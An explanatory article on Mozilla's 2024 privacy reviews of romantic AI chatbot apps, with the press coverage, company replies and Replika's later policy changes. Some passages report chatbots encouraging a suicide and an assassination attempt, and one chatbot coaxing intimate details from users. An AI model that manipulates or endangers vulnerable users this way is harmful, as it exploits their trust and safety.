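# How the press and app makers received Jen Caltrider's findings on AI companion chatbots

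## What did Mozilla's report on romantic chatbots find, and how?

A companion chatbot is an AI program designed for an ongoing personal relationship, in which the user talks to it as a friend, partner or fictional character, usually through a phone app. Romantic chatbots are those that companies market as girlfriends, boyfriends or soulmates. On 14 February 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, the American non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published privacy reviews of 11 romantic chatbots and gave all 11 a warning label.

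The reviews appeared in *Privacy Not Included, a consumer guide that dates from 2017 and judges products on privacy instead of price or performance. The guide's warning label has the same name. Mozilla (2024) called this its first guide devoted solely to AI products and estimated that the 11 apps had been downloaded 100 million times in a year from the Google Play Store alone.

Jen Caltrider created and directed the guide. Caltrider had worked on a master's degree in artificial intelligence before turning to journalism and covering technology for CNN. According to Mozilla, Caltrider worked on the report with colleagues Misha Rykov, a Berlin-based researcher with a background in large technology companies and security consulting, and Zoë MacDonald, a Toronto writer who had covered cybersecurity and e-commerce.

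The 11 apps were Replika, Chai, EVA AI Chat Bot & Soulmate, Romantic AI, Genesia AI Friend & Partner, Talkie Soulful AI, CrushOn.AI, Mimico, iGirl, Anima: AI Friend & Companion, and Anima: My Virtual Boyfriend. The last three come from one developer, Anima, so any fault in its practices can count three times in the percentages. The report's figures do not cover Character.AI, one of the best-known services for talking with invented characters.

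### How the researchers worked

According to Mozilla's *About our Methodology*, Caltrider's team read privacy policies, company websites, news reports, app store listings and customer reviews, all of which any consumer could find. They did not buy products and test them in a laboratory. For the romantic chatbots, they also read the terms and conditions, tried to open accounts with very weak passwords, and counted trackers. A tracker is code in an app or website that sends information about the user or device to another company, often for advertising. The guide's rules require staff to email each company at least three times, starting at least 30 days before publication. Mozilla reported that none of the chatbot companies replied.

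The team then gave each app "dings", the guide's word for marks against a product in one category. Four categories count towards the warning label: how the company uses personal data, how much control users have over it, the company's track record, and the Minimum Security Standards. The standards require encryption, automatic security updates, strong passwords where the product uses passwords, a system for handling vulnerabilities, and a public privacy policy. An app with two dings normally gets the label. The team can also give a ding for untrustworthy AI, but it does not count towards the label because companies publish too little for a fair comparison.

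The guide describes its threshold for the label in two ways. Under the rule in Mozilla's *How to Use This Guide*, a product gets the label automatically if the researchers cannot confirm that it meets the security standards. Mozilla's *EVA AI Chat Bot & Soulmate* (2024) appears to find fault in only one of the four categories that count toward the label, security. EVA AI's label therefore seems to rest on the automatic rule, or on the discretion that the methodology allows in rare cases.

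With this method, Mozilla could see what companies publish and some of what an app does on a phone, but not who reads the data on a company's servers, how long it stays there, or whether anyone sells it. Mozilla concedes that it often can't check whether a company keeps its promises, even when the company answers. Companies also often write their policies to permit more sharing than they currently practise, as Mozilla acknowledges in its methodology, so a permissive policy is good evidence of what a company has reserved the right to do but much weaker evidence of what it does.

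### Security, data use and deletion

The report gives its results mostly as percentages. With only 11 apps, counts are easier to read. (Ten of 11 is closer to 91 percent, but the report has 90.)

| Result | Apps | Percentage in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Not confirmed to meet the Minimum Security Standards | 10 of 11 | 90% |
| No published information on handling vulnerabilities | 8 of 11 | 73% |
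| No clear information on encryption | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Weak passwords accepted | 5 of 11 | 45% |
| Marked down for data use | 10 of 11 | 90% |
| Deletion not assured for every user | 6 of 11 | 54% |

Part of the security result reflects missing information rather than discovered faults. Under the guide's rules, an app does not meet the standards if the researchers cannot find the answer on even one of five items. In Mozilla's *Romantic AI* (2024), they passed the app on security updates and on having a privacy policy. The password item did not apply because the app required no sign-up. They entered "Can't Determine" for encryption and vulnerabilities, and the overall verdict was "Unknown". Romantic AI therefore counts among the ten apps that "failed", although the researchers had found no specific security defect in it. They reached the same "Unknown" verdict in Mozilla's *Talkie Soulful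 AI* (2024), *Mimico* (2024) and *Chai* (2024). Even a "No" could rest on missing information, as in Mozilla's *CrushOn.AI* (2024), where encryption and vulnerabilities are again marked "Can't Determine".

Under the guide's rule, the results depend heavily on whether companies answer their email, and none of these companies did. The guide is open about the rule, and a company that won't say whether it encrypts intimate conversations deserves some suspicion. The one pass was also provisional. In Mozilla's *Genesia AI Friend & Partner* (2024), the researchers wrote that they "think" the app meets the standards, and noted that its Google Play listing contradicted its privacy policy on encryption.

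The password finding is firmer, because the researchers tested it themselves. Mozilla's *iGirl* (2024) and *Anima* (2024) report that those apps accepted the password "1", and Mozilla's *Replika* (2024) reports that Replika accepted a string of eight ones. EVA AI accepted "1111". By elimination, the fifth app is Anima's virtual boyfriend, which Mozilla described as identical to the standard Anima companion apart from gender. Five of 11 understates the problem in one respect, because another five apps had no password of their own to judge. People signed in to those through Google or a similar account, or did not sign in at all. Of the six apps that the researchers rated on passwords, only Genesia passed.

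Mozilla gives a chatbot the same ding for data use whether the company says it sells personal data, says it shares data for advertising, or publishes too little for anyone to tell whether it does either. The Decoder, a technology news site, reduced these three cases to one, writing that 90 percent of the chatbots "may sell" personal data.

Talkie is an example of selling, though the researchers put the word in quotation marks. Talkie acknowledges in its policy that the law may treat its dealings with advertising partners as a "sale". Those partners receive behavioural data, meaning records of how someone uses an app or site, such as links clicked, pages visited and device identifiers. Talkie promises not to share with them anything users write, say or upload to the chatbot. Mimico's makers state that they never sell personal information but may share it for marketing. Mozilla marked Genesia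 down because it could not work out which data the company shared, with whom, or why.

The researchers marked down every app except EVA AI on this point, though EVA AI differs little from Romantic AI. Both companies promise that they "neither rent nor sell your information to anybody", and EVA AI names more advertising firms among its partners than Romantic AI does. The researchers marked Romantic AI down for sharing data for marketing and for poorly explained transfers to Russia, but they had also detected EVA AI sending data to Facebook. Another reviewer could have marked down all 11 apps based on the same documents.

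CrushOn.AI, one of the 11 apps Mozilla reviewed, says in its privacy policy that it may collect information about prescribed medication, gender-affirming care and sexual health, including from users' chats. The policy cites a Washington State law on consumer health data, so some of the list may reflect legal caution more than a plan to gather medical details. Even so, the company reserves the right to train its models on chats. Most of the apps offered no way to refuse such training, and Mozilla named Genesia as the only one that did.

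The evidence in Mozilla's report is weaker than its heading that about half of the apps "won't let you delete your personal data". For five of the six apps concerned, the researchers said only that they could not confirm that all users had a right to deletion regardless of location. For the sixth, CrushOn.AI, they said that not all users can exercise their data rights. The policies usually tied deletion to local law, which leaves a user in the European Union better placed than one in a country with weak privacy rules. Mozilla also warned that even where deletion exists, a company might not treat conversations as personal information.

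### The tracker figure

The report found an average of 2,663 trackers per minute. Mozilla immediately noted that Romantic AI, with 24,354 in one minute, had pulled the average "way, way up". If the average covers all 11 apps, the other ten averaged about 494 trackers per minute.

The individual reviews suggest that the average covers only ten apps. Their counts for one minute are 24,354 for Romantic AI, 955 for EVA AI, 500 for Genesia, 257 for iGirl, 223 for Talkie, 138 for Anima's standard companion, 58 each for Mimico and Chai, and 45 for CrushOn.AI. Replika's count was 210 in five minutes, or 42 a minute. These add up to 26,630, exactly ten times 2,663. For the average to hold over 11 apps, Anima's virtual boyfriend would need a count of 2,663, but the report's second-highest count is 955. Without Romantic AI, the other nine average about 253, which is lower than the simple calculation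 implies and fits the remark in the Romantic AI review that most apps sent out "a couple hundred".

The researchers' figures probably count transmissions rather than distinct trackers, though this is an inference. They define trackers as "little bits of code", but 24,354 separate pieces of tracking code in one app is hard to believe. Elsewhere they wrote that Romantic AI "sent out" its trackers, and in the iGirl review they called them "tracking signals". Exodus Privacy's *Replika* (2024), an analysis of the app's code from November 2024, lists six trackers, including Facebook Analytics and the marketing service AppsFlyer. Caltrider's team tried a different version of the app, but six trackers could easily produce 210 transmissions in five minutes.

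On that reading, 24,354 measures how often Romantic AI contacted outside servers, not how many companies received data or what the data contained. One badly written component that reports every screen movement might account for much of it. Mozilla cautioned that not all the trackers were necessarily bad and that some might serve legitimate purposes such as handling subscriptions. The time period is also uncertain, because the text of the iGirl review gives 257 signals in five minutes, while the data field beneath it gives 257 in one minute.

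### Warnings beyond privacy

Caltrider's team also warned that the chatbots might harm their users, but this part of the report relies on different and mostly weaker evidence.

The researchers first complained that they could learn almost nothing about how the AI models worked, what data had gone into them, or what stopped a chatbot from producing harmful replies. They marked down all 11 apps for untrustworthy AI. In the individual reviews, they answered the question of whether the AI was untrustworthy with "Yes" for Replika, Chai and CrushOn.AI, and "Can't Determine" for at least seven others. They did give Chai credit, though, for describing its technical set-up.

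Caltrider warned that this opacity leaves users open to manipulation. Users come to trust a romantic chatbot and give it intimate information, but they can neither inspect nor control the model behind it. In Mozilla's announcement, Caltrider asked what would stop "bad actors" from using such a relationship to push people towards frightening ideologies or towards harming themselves or others. The report cites two cases from earlier news coverage: a man who killed himself after a Chai chatbot reportedly encouraged him to, and another whom a Replika chatbot encouraged to try to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Both cases suggest that a chatbot's replies can influence a vulnerable person, but neither involves a company or an outsider steering the user on purpose. Caltrider's warning about deliberate manipulation was a prediction, and Mozilla accepted that the companies probably meant no harm.

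Rykov went further, saying that AI girlfriends "specialize in delivering dependency, loneliness, and toxicity". The team had not surveyed or interviewed users, so its own research could not establish that. The researchers did find disturbing, pornographic or illicit material on three of the apps, which took an average of five clicks and 15 seconds to reach. They attached content warnings to CrushOn.AI, Chai and Talkie. EVA AI's chatbot also pressed users for personal details, with lines such as "I'm your best partner and wanna know everything."

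The charge about mental health claims is the easiest to check because the apps' marketing and terms were both public. Romantic AI said on its website that the app was "here to maintain your MENTAL HEALTH", but said in its terms that it provided no medical care, mental health service or other professional help. EVA AI advertised software to improve "mood and wellbeing" and disclaimed any therapeutic benefit in its terms. Mozilla called this deceptive marketing. Talkie differed in that it made both statements in its terms of service, where it called itself a "self-help program" and refused liability for losses from using it.

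## How did the press report the findings, and what did Caltrider add in interviews?

None of the outlets discussed here disputed Mozilla's findings, but they differed in how much reporting they added and in which of two Mozilla texts they relied on. The main report, *Happy Valentine's Day! Romantic AI chatbots don't have your privacy at heart*, includes the percentages for data use and deletion and the average of 2,663 trackers per minute. The press release, *Creepy.exe* (2024), omits these figures and gives only Romantic AI's count of 24,354 trackers, so journalists who worked mainly from it had less chance to misreport the figures that are easiest to misread.

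### What each outlet did

WIRED interviewed Caltrider, asked the companies for comment and quoted outside experts, and Ars Technica republished the article. TechNewsWorld also spoke to Caltrider and several specialists for its article *Mozilla Recommends 'Swiping Left' on AI Romance Apps*. One of them, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the apps might help people exploring their sexuality try out conversations that would embarrass them with another person. Hoffman-Andrews thought this would work only if companies did not train AI on private chats, show them to human evaluators or sell anything deduced from them, and if users could delete their chats permanently.

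Quartz, a business news site, wrote its own story, with a statement from Caltrider and quotations from the companies' legal documents. In one quoted clause, Romantic AI's users acknowledge that they are talking to software "whose activity we cannot constantly control". Quartz had also searched OpenAI's store of customised ChatGPT versions in January 2024, the day after it opened, and found at least eight "girlfriend" chatbots despite OpenAI's ban on them. Mozilla's press release described the store as "flooded" with relationship chatbots but gave no number.

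The Next Web (TNW) interviewed Rykov instead of Caltrider. Much of TNW's *Don't trust AI girlfriends* (2024) follows the press release, including its wording that Replika was "definitely" sharing behavioural data and "possibly" selling it. TNW added that Mozilla suspected the apps' trackers of breaching the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, because they can send data to advertisers without explicit consent. That accusation is not in the main report or the press release.

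The Associated Press used the report in its Valentine's Day feature, which Fortune carried. Hadero (2024) built the story, *AI girlfriends and boyfriends are making their mark amid artificial intelligence boom*, around Derek Carrier, a 39-year-old Michigan man with a genetic disorder that makes dating difficult. Carrier had grown attached to a chatbot on Paradot, an app Mozilla did not review. Mozilla's findings take up two paragraphs. Hadero also described a Stanford survey of roughly 1,000 students who had used Replika for more than a month. A small share said the app displaced their human relationships, and about three times as many said it stimulated those relationships.

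That is some evidence against Rykov's claim that such apps specialise in dependency and loneliness, and Mozilla had collected no evidence from users. But the survey left out anyone who had stopped using Replika within a month, and most of the students did not say how the app affected their relationships.

The Malaysian newspaper The Star took *Scathing critiques of AI girlfriend apps may only fuel their popularity* (2024) from Inc., an American business magazine. The article predicted that the criticism would bring the apps more customers, citing the 10 million users that Replika claimed and a waiting list of more than 15,000 people for a chatbot based on the influencer Caryn Marjorie. These figures show demand for the products but not how anyone reacted to Mozilla's warning. The article also misdated the report to 15 January.

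Gizmodo, a technology site, put data collection in its headline, *Your AI Girlfriend Is a Data-Harvesting Horror Show*. It was also one of four outlets, with Quartz, The Star and The Decoder, to quote Rykov's line that AI girlfriends "are not your friends", the best-known line in the coverage. All four credited it correctly. TNW misattributed another quotation to Rykov, the question about what would stop "bad actors" from building manipulative chatbots. Mozilla's press release and Quartz both attribute that question to Caltrider.

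### From "may" to "would"

Mozilla wrote in a heading that all but one of the apps "may share or sell your personal data". The "may" covered three cases: selling data, sharing it for purposes such as advertising, and publishing too little for anyone to tell. Two years later, John Browning, a former Texas appeals court judge, stated the claim much more firmly in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (2026), an article in the *North Carolina Journal of Law & Technology*. He reported that 90 percent of the apps "would share or sell user data for targeted ads".

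| Source | Selling or sharing of data | Trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation, main report | "may share or sell", with all three cases | Average, with the outlier explained |
| Hadero | All three cases | Not mentioned |
| Quartz | All three cases | Not mentioned |
| The Star | "may share or sell" | Not mentioned |
| The Decoder | "may sell" in the headline, "can share or sell" in the text | Not mentioned |
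| Gizmodo | "sell or share" in the opening, "may sell or share" further down | Average, with the outlier explained |
| TNW | No overall figure | Romantic AI's count only |
| TechNewsWorld | No overall figure | Not mentioned |
| Browning | "would share or sell" | Average and Romantic AI's count, with no explanation |

Hadero and Quartz reported this point best because both included the case of missing information. The Star and The Decoder left it out, though they kept the qualifier "may" or "can".

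Gizmodo wrote in its opening paragraph that almost all the apps sell or share "the data they collect". This is defensible because Mozilla had detected trackers in the apps it tested, and by its own definition trackers pass information to other companies, so most of the apps probably were sharing some behavioural data. But Gizmodo's sentence begins with chatbots harvesting "shockingly personal information", and a reader would naturally take "the data" to include intimate conversations. Mozilla had no evidence that ten companies were selling or sharing those. Gizmodo restored the "may" three paragraphs later, where people who read only the opening would have missed it.

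Browning's footnotes for the Mozilla findings lead to a news story by Thomas Germain in Quartz, not to Mozilla. The story is separate from Quartz's own article, and Quartz evidently carried it from Gizmodo, since the words Browning quotes match the Gizmodo article. Gizmodo had written that the apps "may sell or share user data for targeted ads and other purposes". Browning changed "may" to "would", dropped "other purposes", and did not mention the companies that had merely published too little information. The claim is wrong as a statement about ten apps, because Genesia was one of those companies. A lawyer who followed the footnote to the news story would need to go one step further to see the original qualification.

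Browning also gave the tracker average and Romantic AI's count in the same sentence as separate, "staggering" facts, although Gizmodo had explained that Romantic AI's count produced the average.

Gizmodo and Browning repeated the claim about deletion in Mozilla's heading, which was stronger than Mozilla's evidence supported. The Star went further and told readers that anything they said to those apps became "third-party property for posterity". Mozilla deserves much of the blame for this error.

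Some coverage also stated the claim about health data more strongly. Quartz kept the "may collect" wording from CrushOn.AI's policy and added the company's stated purpose of running the chats and monitoring them for safety. Gizmodo wrote that CrushOn.AI "collects" such details. Rykov, who had worked on the reviews, told TNW that "some apps" were highlighting users' health conditions and flagging when they received medication or gender-affirming care. The main report names only CrushOn.AI on this point, and a list of what a company may collect does not show that it flags anyone.

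Caltrider was still discussing the subject in October 2024, on a 25-minute podcast from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, with CDT research fellow Michal Luria. In its description of the episode, *Talking Tech with Jen Caltrider & Michal Luria on AI Companions* (2024), CDT wrote that many developers "lack mature privacy and security protocols" and leave health details "unprotected". Mozilla's reviewers had mostly been unable to tell whether this was the case. Caltrider may have put it differently from CDT.

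### Caltrider's explanations

In interviews and statements, Caltrider explained why the researchers treated romantic chatbots as a special privacy problem. Caltrider told TechNewsWorld that developers build these apps to draw out personal details, because a chatbot that knows more about someone's life can talk to them better and become their "soulmate". In the press release, Caltrider recalled when giving your age, sex and location in a chatroom counted as a privacy mistake, and called that "downright secretive" compared with what people now tell AI girlfriends.

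Mozilla usually objects when a product collects more data than its service needs, but it conceded in its main report that this test is hard to apply when "taking your intimate and personal data *is* the service". One of its proposed remedies has the same problem. According to TNW, the researchers ideally wanted the chatbots to practise data minimisation, which means collecting only the data a product needs to work. Almost anything a user confides in an artificial partner could meet that standard. Rules on what companies do with the data once they have it look more promising.

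In a statement to Quartz, Caltrider argued that companies should explain whether and how they train AI models on conversations, and should let users delete their data or opt out of training. TNW reported that Mozilla demanded a stricter opt-in system, in which a company could train only on the chats of people who had agreed to it. Mozilla cited Genesia's opt-out as proof that companies could offer a choice, but an opt-out would not meet this stricter standard.

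Caltrider told TechNewsWorld that most of the 11 apps came from small companies "that you couldn't find a lot of information about". In the same article, Brandon Torio of the security company Synack said small companies can enter the market easily because a few lines of code are enough to prepare a model like ChatGPT for romantic conversation. In the press release, Caltrider concluded that developers who often "can't even build a website" or write a full privacy policy probably do not care much about their users' privacy.

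That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is indirect evidence. Mozilla marked down only Replika for a bad track record, and the main report described Replika as older and seemingly more established than the rest. The researchers wondered whether the other companies' records were clean "or just short". An unknown developer may be careless, or it may have been less likely to be caught because it has had less time and attention.

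Caltrider also told TechNewsWorld that it was "deceptive and confusing" for companies to market mental health or self-help apps and then deny in the small print that they offered any mental health service. This concern predates the Valentine's Day report. Mozilla Foundation's *Are mental health apps better or worse at privacy in 2023* (2023) lists Replika among five apps that the team added at readers' request, alongside the mental health service Cerebral, so some readers apparently already thought of the chatbot as a mental health app.

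In a Reddit question-and-answer session about Mozilla's guide, Caltrider said that downloading an app and registering may count as consent. A user who wants to withdraw consent may have to delete the app, Caltrider said, and the company can change its policy whenever it likes. The website Best of AMA has a copy of the session. Caltrider also recommended an article on the subject that The Verge had published in May 2022, almost two years before the romantic chatbot reviews. The article was about mental health apps.

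Caltrider's most vivid warning, given to TechNewsWorld, was that a romantic chatbot would be "manipulation on steroids" for "an evil person who wants to manipulate people". The person would build a chatbot that got to know someone vulnerable and became their friend, then use the friendship to change what they thought and did. The main report compared this with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data, and argued that relationship chatbots could do "much worse more easily". Each step is plausible, and the apps already perform the early ones as part of their normal service, but Caltrider did not point to anyone who had used such a friendship to change a user's thinking or behaviour.

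Users can do only a little to protect themselves. Mozilla recommended a strong password, regular updates and limits on the app's access to location, photos, camera and microphone. The Decoder repeated Mozilla's most important advice, which was to tell the chatbot nothing you would not want a cousin or colleague to read. Anyone who followed that rule strictly would give up much of what makes a romantic chatbot attractive.

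The rest of the advice depends on what the companies allow. Mozilla told users to opt out of AI training where possible and to request deletion of their data when they left an app, but it had found only one app with an opt-out and six that did not guarantee deletion for all users. James E. Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that helps victims of identity crime, similarly advised TechNewsWorld's readers to use their opt-out rights, which also requires companies to offer an opt-out. Rykov told TNW that once people have shared sensitive information online, "there's no getting it back".

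Phone settings also can't control what a company gives the authorities. Mozilla warned in the main report that most companies say they can share users' information with governments or law enforcement without a court order, and that romantic chatbots were no exception. Hadero, Quartz, Gizmodo, TNW, TechNewsWorld, The Decoder and The Star all left this out, although it may matter more than the number of trackers to someone who has confided in a chatbot.

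## How did the app makers respond?

None of the companies replied to Mozilla's emails, and most, including Romantic AI and Anima AI, did not answer WIRED either. Chai and CrushOn.AI also ignored a request for comment, according to Business Insider's *AI girlfriends will only break your heart, privacy experts warn* (2024). EVA AI and Replika did reply to journalists.

Mozilla had more success with mental health apps a year earlier. About eight of the 27 apps it reviewed again in 2023 had improved, and the Mozilla Foundation wrote that the changes came after its researchers asked for them. Moodfit began to require strong passwords. Woebot and Youper also tightened their password rules, and both promised that users could have their data deleted no matter where they lived.

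### EVA AI's reply

Kamilla Saifulina, responding for EVA AI, admitted to WIRED that the app's password rules might create vulnerabilities and promised to review them. The day after Mozilla published its findings, a spokesperson told Business Insider that the review was under way. Neither statement shows that EVA AI stopped accepting "1111" as a password.

Saifulina also said that users' chats were private and that EVA AI did not use them for pretraining. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. Developers usually then adjust the model with smaller sets of examples, which can include real conversations, and Saifulina's denial does not cover that stage. The denial still gave users more information than the company's documents, in which Mozilla had found nothing about training on chats or opting out.

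Saifulina's assurance that chats are private fits the promise in EVA AI's policy not to sell data, which Mozilla praised when it declined to mark the app down for data use. But the same policy allows the company to share chats with "affiliate companies or legal representatives, or service", and it is unclear what "service" refers to. EVA AI's terms also give it a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy, display and distribute users' "information and content". Many online services use similar boilerplate, and Mozilla did not report that EVA AI had displayed anyone's chats. Still, a user who had read only Saifulina's assurance would not expect the company to have such a licence.

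EVA AI told Business Insider that it keeps "meticulous control" of its language models and prohibits discussion of subjects such as suicide, paedophilia, and political and religious opinions. If these prohibitions work, they would address part of Caltrider's worry about chatbots that push people towards extreme ideas or self-harm, but not Mozilla's complaint that the model itself is opaque.

### Replika's dispute with Mozilla

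Luka, the American company that makes Replika, had a longer quarrel with the researchers. In May 2023 the Mozilla Foundation called Replika "perhaps the worst app we've ever reviewed". Mozilla's accompanying press release, *Shady mental health apps inch toward privacy and security improvements* (2023), accused the app of having weak password requirements, sharing personal data with advertisers, and recording the photos, videos and messages that people sent to the chatbot.

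The researchers returned to Replika for the Valentine's Day report, and Mozilla said it had "not really" got any better, though by then it shared the title of worst product with the carmaker Tesla. In the 2024 review, Replika passed on encryption, updates, handling of vulnerabilities and having a privacy policy, and failed only on passwords, so it could apparently have met the Minimum Security Standards by changing one setting.

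In a 2023 statement, Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder and chief executive at the time, disputed several of the findings and denied that the company used conversations for advertising. In February 2024, a Replika representative told Business Insider that the company had never sold user data or "supported advertising", and that "the only use of user data is to improve conversations."

Kuyda's denial about conversations is consistent with the company's written statements. Replika's policy barred any use of chat content for marketing or advertising, which Mozilla welcomed in 2024. Luka told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, the same thing in March 2023, before Mozilla's first review, according to the authority's decision on the app, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). These are all the company's own claims, but a false statement to a regulator carries more risk than one to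 a reporter.

Kuyda's denial did not address Mozilla's advertising complaint, which concerned behavioural data. Mozilla's 2023 press release listed sharing data with advertisers and recording chats as separate faults. It did not allege that advertisers received the chats, though a hurried reader could have thought it did. Kuyda and Mozilla could therefore both be right.

The representative's broader denial is much harder to defend. Under the policy Mozilla quoted that same month, Replika shared website visitors' clicks, page visits, IP addresses and advertising identifiers with advertising companies, and acknowledged that the law might treat this as a "sale". The researchers had also detected the app sending data to Facebook and AppsFlyer. The claim that Replika "never sold" data may be true in the everyday sense of exchanging it for money, but California's privacy law also counts exchanges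 for other benefits as sales. The denial that Replika "supported advertising" may have meant only that it showed no other companies' advertisements.

Replika's claim that it used "user data" only to improve conversations conflicted with its own policy, which allowed it to use account, device and usage data to send marketing emails and target advertisements for Replika itself. Even if "user data" meant only chats, Mozilla pointed out that the company had reserved the right to anonymise them and use them for its "business and marketing strategies". That right is also hard to reconcile with the promise never to use chats for marketing.

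Mozilla objected that Replika's policy did not explain how far the company used sensitive chats to train its models. Luka had already explained this privately to the Garante on 8 May 2023, six days after Mozilla's first review. It said it refined its language model with reactions such as "like" or "offensive", users' ratings of how a conversation had gone, and short snippets of chat that gave context for those ratings. Luka said it shuffled the snippets at random and removed names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers from them.

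Replika trained on pieces of users' conversations. Mozilla warned that people can often re-identify such data, and a passage about an illness or a divorce may identify someone without naming them. Using short, shuffled snippets reduces that risk but does not eliminate it. The researchers wanted Replika to ask for separate, explicit consent before training on sensitive chats, but Luka's description of the process does not include this step.

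Mozilla also reported that users could not erase individual messages or their chat history without deleting the whole account, and that even this might not remove everything. Replika had promised to delete data that people provided "based on your consent", which might not cover data it held on another legal ground. *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats* (Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues, 2024), a study of Replika's legal documents by researchers at the University of Vaasa in Finland, found the same ambiguity. It also found that the opt-outs from advertising covered the website but apparently not the app.

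These researchers had read Mozilla's review and chose Replika partly because it was a well-known "shady case", so their reading of the policy is not fully independent of Mozilla's. Their practical test is stronger evidence. On 28 March, one author asked Luka for a copy of his personal data, which the policy said he had a right to, and he had not received it by 10 August. European law normally allows a company one month to answer, or three in complicated cases. One request can't show how Luka treats everyone.

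### How Replika's policy changed

The first change came after Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted Replika in February 2023. Luka, the app's maker, told the Garante that it had updated its privacy policy to fix the problems the regulator had identified, and later submitted a version dated 12 June 2023. By its 2024 review, Mozilla had noticed a new section that allowed anyone to request deletion.

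Replika has since rewritten much of its *Privacy Policy*. The table compares the late November 2026 version with the terms and assurances that Mozilla recorded.

| Subject | February 2024, from Mozilla's review | Late November 2026, from Replika's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chats in advertising | Barred | Barred |
| Data for advertisers | Clicks, page visits, IP address, advertising identifier, browser type | These, plus app installs, sign-ups, purchases and the amount paid |
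| Opting out of advertising | Through the website | Through the website or the app |
| Training on chats | Not clearly explained | Small portions, anonymised immediately |
| Other companies' AI models | None in use | Outside providers receive conversation data |
| People reading chats | Replika promised that nobody could | Human review "where necessary" for safety |
| How long Replika keeps chats | As long as "necessary" | 24 months for text and 12 for most photos, videos and voice messages, while the account is open |

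The storage limits are the clearest improvement. Replika also promises to delete profiles, memories and preferences within 60 days of an account closing, although it keeps financial records for ten years. Anyone can delete an account in the settings, but the formal right to deletion still depends on where the user lives, which was one of Mozilla's original objections.

Users also have more control over advertising. In Europe, Brazil and some other places, Replika now asks for consent before sharing data for advertising, and it honours Global Privacy Control, a browser signal for opting out of the sale and sharing of personal data. Elsewhere, it shares data unless the user objects. This can include a scrambled version of the user's email address, which Meta or Google can match to their own account holders. The list of shared data is longer than before, but this may reflect fuller disclosure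 more than new tracking, since the app was already contacting Facebook and AppsFlyer in 2024. The company's notice to Californians now says "We 'sell' and 'share' your personal information", which seems to contradict what its representative told Business Insider.

Two of the changes weaken privacy. In 2024 Replika said it had stopped using a model developed with OpenAI and relied entirely on its own. It now sends conversation data to other companies' language, image and voice models. Replika says it removes identifying details first and forbids these companies to train on the data, but more companies now handle the chats. The second change is the introduction of human review. There is a good reason for it, because a person may need to look at messages that suggest a crisis, but it ends a promise that Mozilla had specifically praised.

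The company has also become stricter about sensitive subjects. In 2024 it told users not to provide sensitive information if they did not want Replika to process it. It now tells them not to discuss their health, sex life, religion or politics with the chatbot, and treats those who do so after seeing the notice as having given explicit consent. Yet Replika may ask new users about their relationships and "what is on your mind lately" before they have opened an account. Few people could answer that, or use a companion chatbot for long, without mentioning a subject they have been told to avoid.

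Most of these revisions seem to date from after the middle of 2024, since Piispanen and colleagues were still using the older terms that year. None of the documents attributes the changes to Mozilla, and regulators are a more likely influence. The new policy states a legal basis for each use of data. Luka had failed to do this before February 2023, according to *AI*, a European Data Protection Board notice about Italy's later fine. Mozilla's simplest complaint was about passwords, and Replika still tells users to choose a strong one without mentioning a minimum standard.

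### Kuyda's case for companion apps

Kuyda stepped down as head of Replika in early 2025 to found a software company called Wabi. Dmytro Klochko has led Replika since then, with Kuyda as an adviser. She was speaking as Replika's founder and adviser when the German journalist Tasnim Rödder interviewed her in October 2025. MindSite News published the interview in February 2026 as *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*.

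Kuyda defended companion apps as tools that can help or harm, like a knife that can kill someone or make a salad. She argued that loneliness was widespread before the apps existed and that well-designed ones could reduce it. She cited a study that Replika "did with Harvard" as evidence that the app can ease loneliness and suicidal thoughts. When Rödder mentioned research that had found negative effects, Kuyda allowed that it might be "partly right". She said the apps' founders were responsible for safety and admitted that she could not guarantee that no Replika user would come to harm.

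She also described Replika as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one". Replika's policy is that the app is not a medical or health service and that users should not mention diagnoses or treatment to it. Mozilla had criticised other romantic chatbots for the same mismatch between what they offered and what they disclaimed. Kuyda disputed the romantic label, telling Rödder, without giving a figure, that only a small number of people used Replika for romantic relationships.

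Kuyda's view of data was the opposite of Mozilla's. Replika was testing a version that could connect to a user's email, calendar, music, chats and purchases. Kuyda presented this as an advantage, because no human could see all that information together and find the connections. Caltrider thought the same access would make the app more dangerous in the wrong hands.

Asked about laws on companion apps, including one due to take effect in California in January 2026, Kuyda said, "I don't like it." She wanted the industry to develop standards with researchers, and argued that regulation can really only ban things. Replika's own history weakens her argument. Luka told the Garante that, after the regulator stepped in, it had put an age check on every registration page, blocked rejected minors from immediately trying another birth date, and revised its privacy policy. Kuyda told Rödder that the Italian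 case was mainly about "simple things" such as the age check, but the company had not done them before the regulator acted.

Kuyda was equally dismissive of asking users for identity documents. "That would be crazy," she said, because Replika would have to store government IDs alongside extremely sensitive data. About a year later, Replika's policy allowed age checks by selfie or identity document where the law requires them or the company doubts someone's stated age. An outside firm, Incode, handles the checks that a phone cannot do alone and must delete the images within 24 hours. Replika receives only an age band and the time of the check, so it does not have to store the IDs Kuyda was worried about.

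## Did later events bear out the warnings?

Since February 2024, hackers and careless operators have exposed intimate conversations with companion chatbots, Italy has fined Replika's maker €5 million, and Character.AI has put millions of users' chats up for sale in bankruptcy. Much of this resembles what Mozilla warned about. But of these services, Mozilla had reviewed only Replika, and Italy's case against it began a year before Mozilla's Valentine's Day report.

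### Who used the report

Outside the press, the report has two documented uses. One is Incident 636 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, where it appears on the *Replika chatbot* page. The database's editors dated the incident to the day Mozilla published its findings and attached five reports. Their summary says the chatbots "are found to exploit user privacy" by harvesting sensitive information for sharing and targeted advertising. Here too, Mozilla's "may" was left out. The editors also list the users of six apps among those harmed, although Mozilla had not identified anyone injured by the apps' data practices.

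The other is Browning's law journal article, which overstated the figure for selling and sharing data. Browning used Mozilla's findings to argue that invasive data collection is part of companion apps' business model, then discussed possible regulation by New York, California and Congress. There is no sign that a court, regulator or legislature has relied on Mozilla's report, though lawmakers may read articles like Browning's. The report therefore deserves no credit for the official action described below.

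### Leaks of intimate chats

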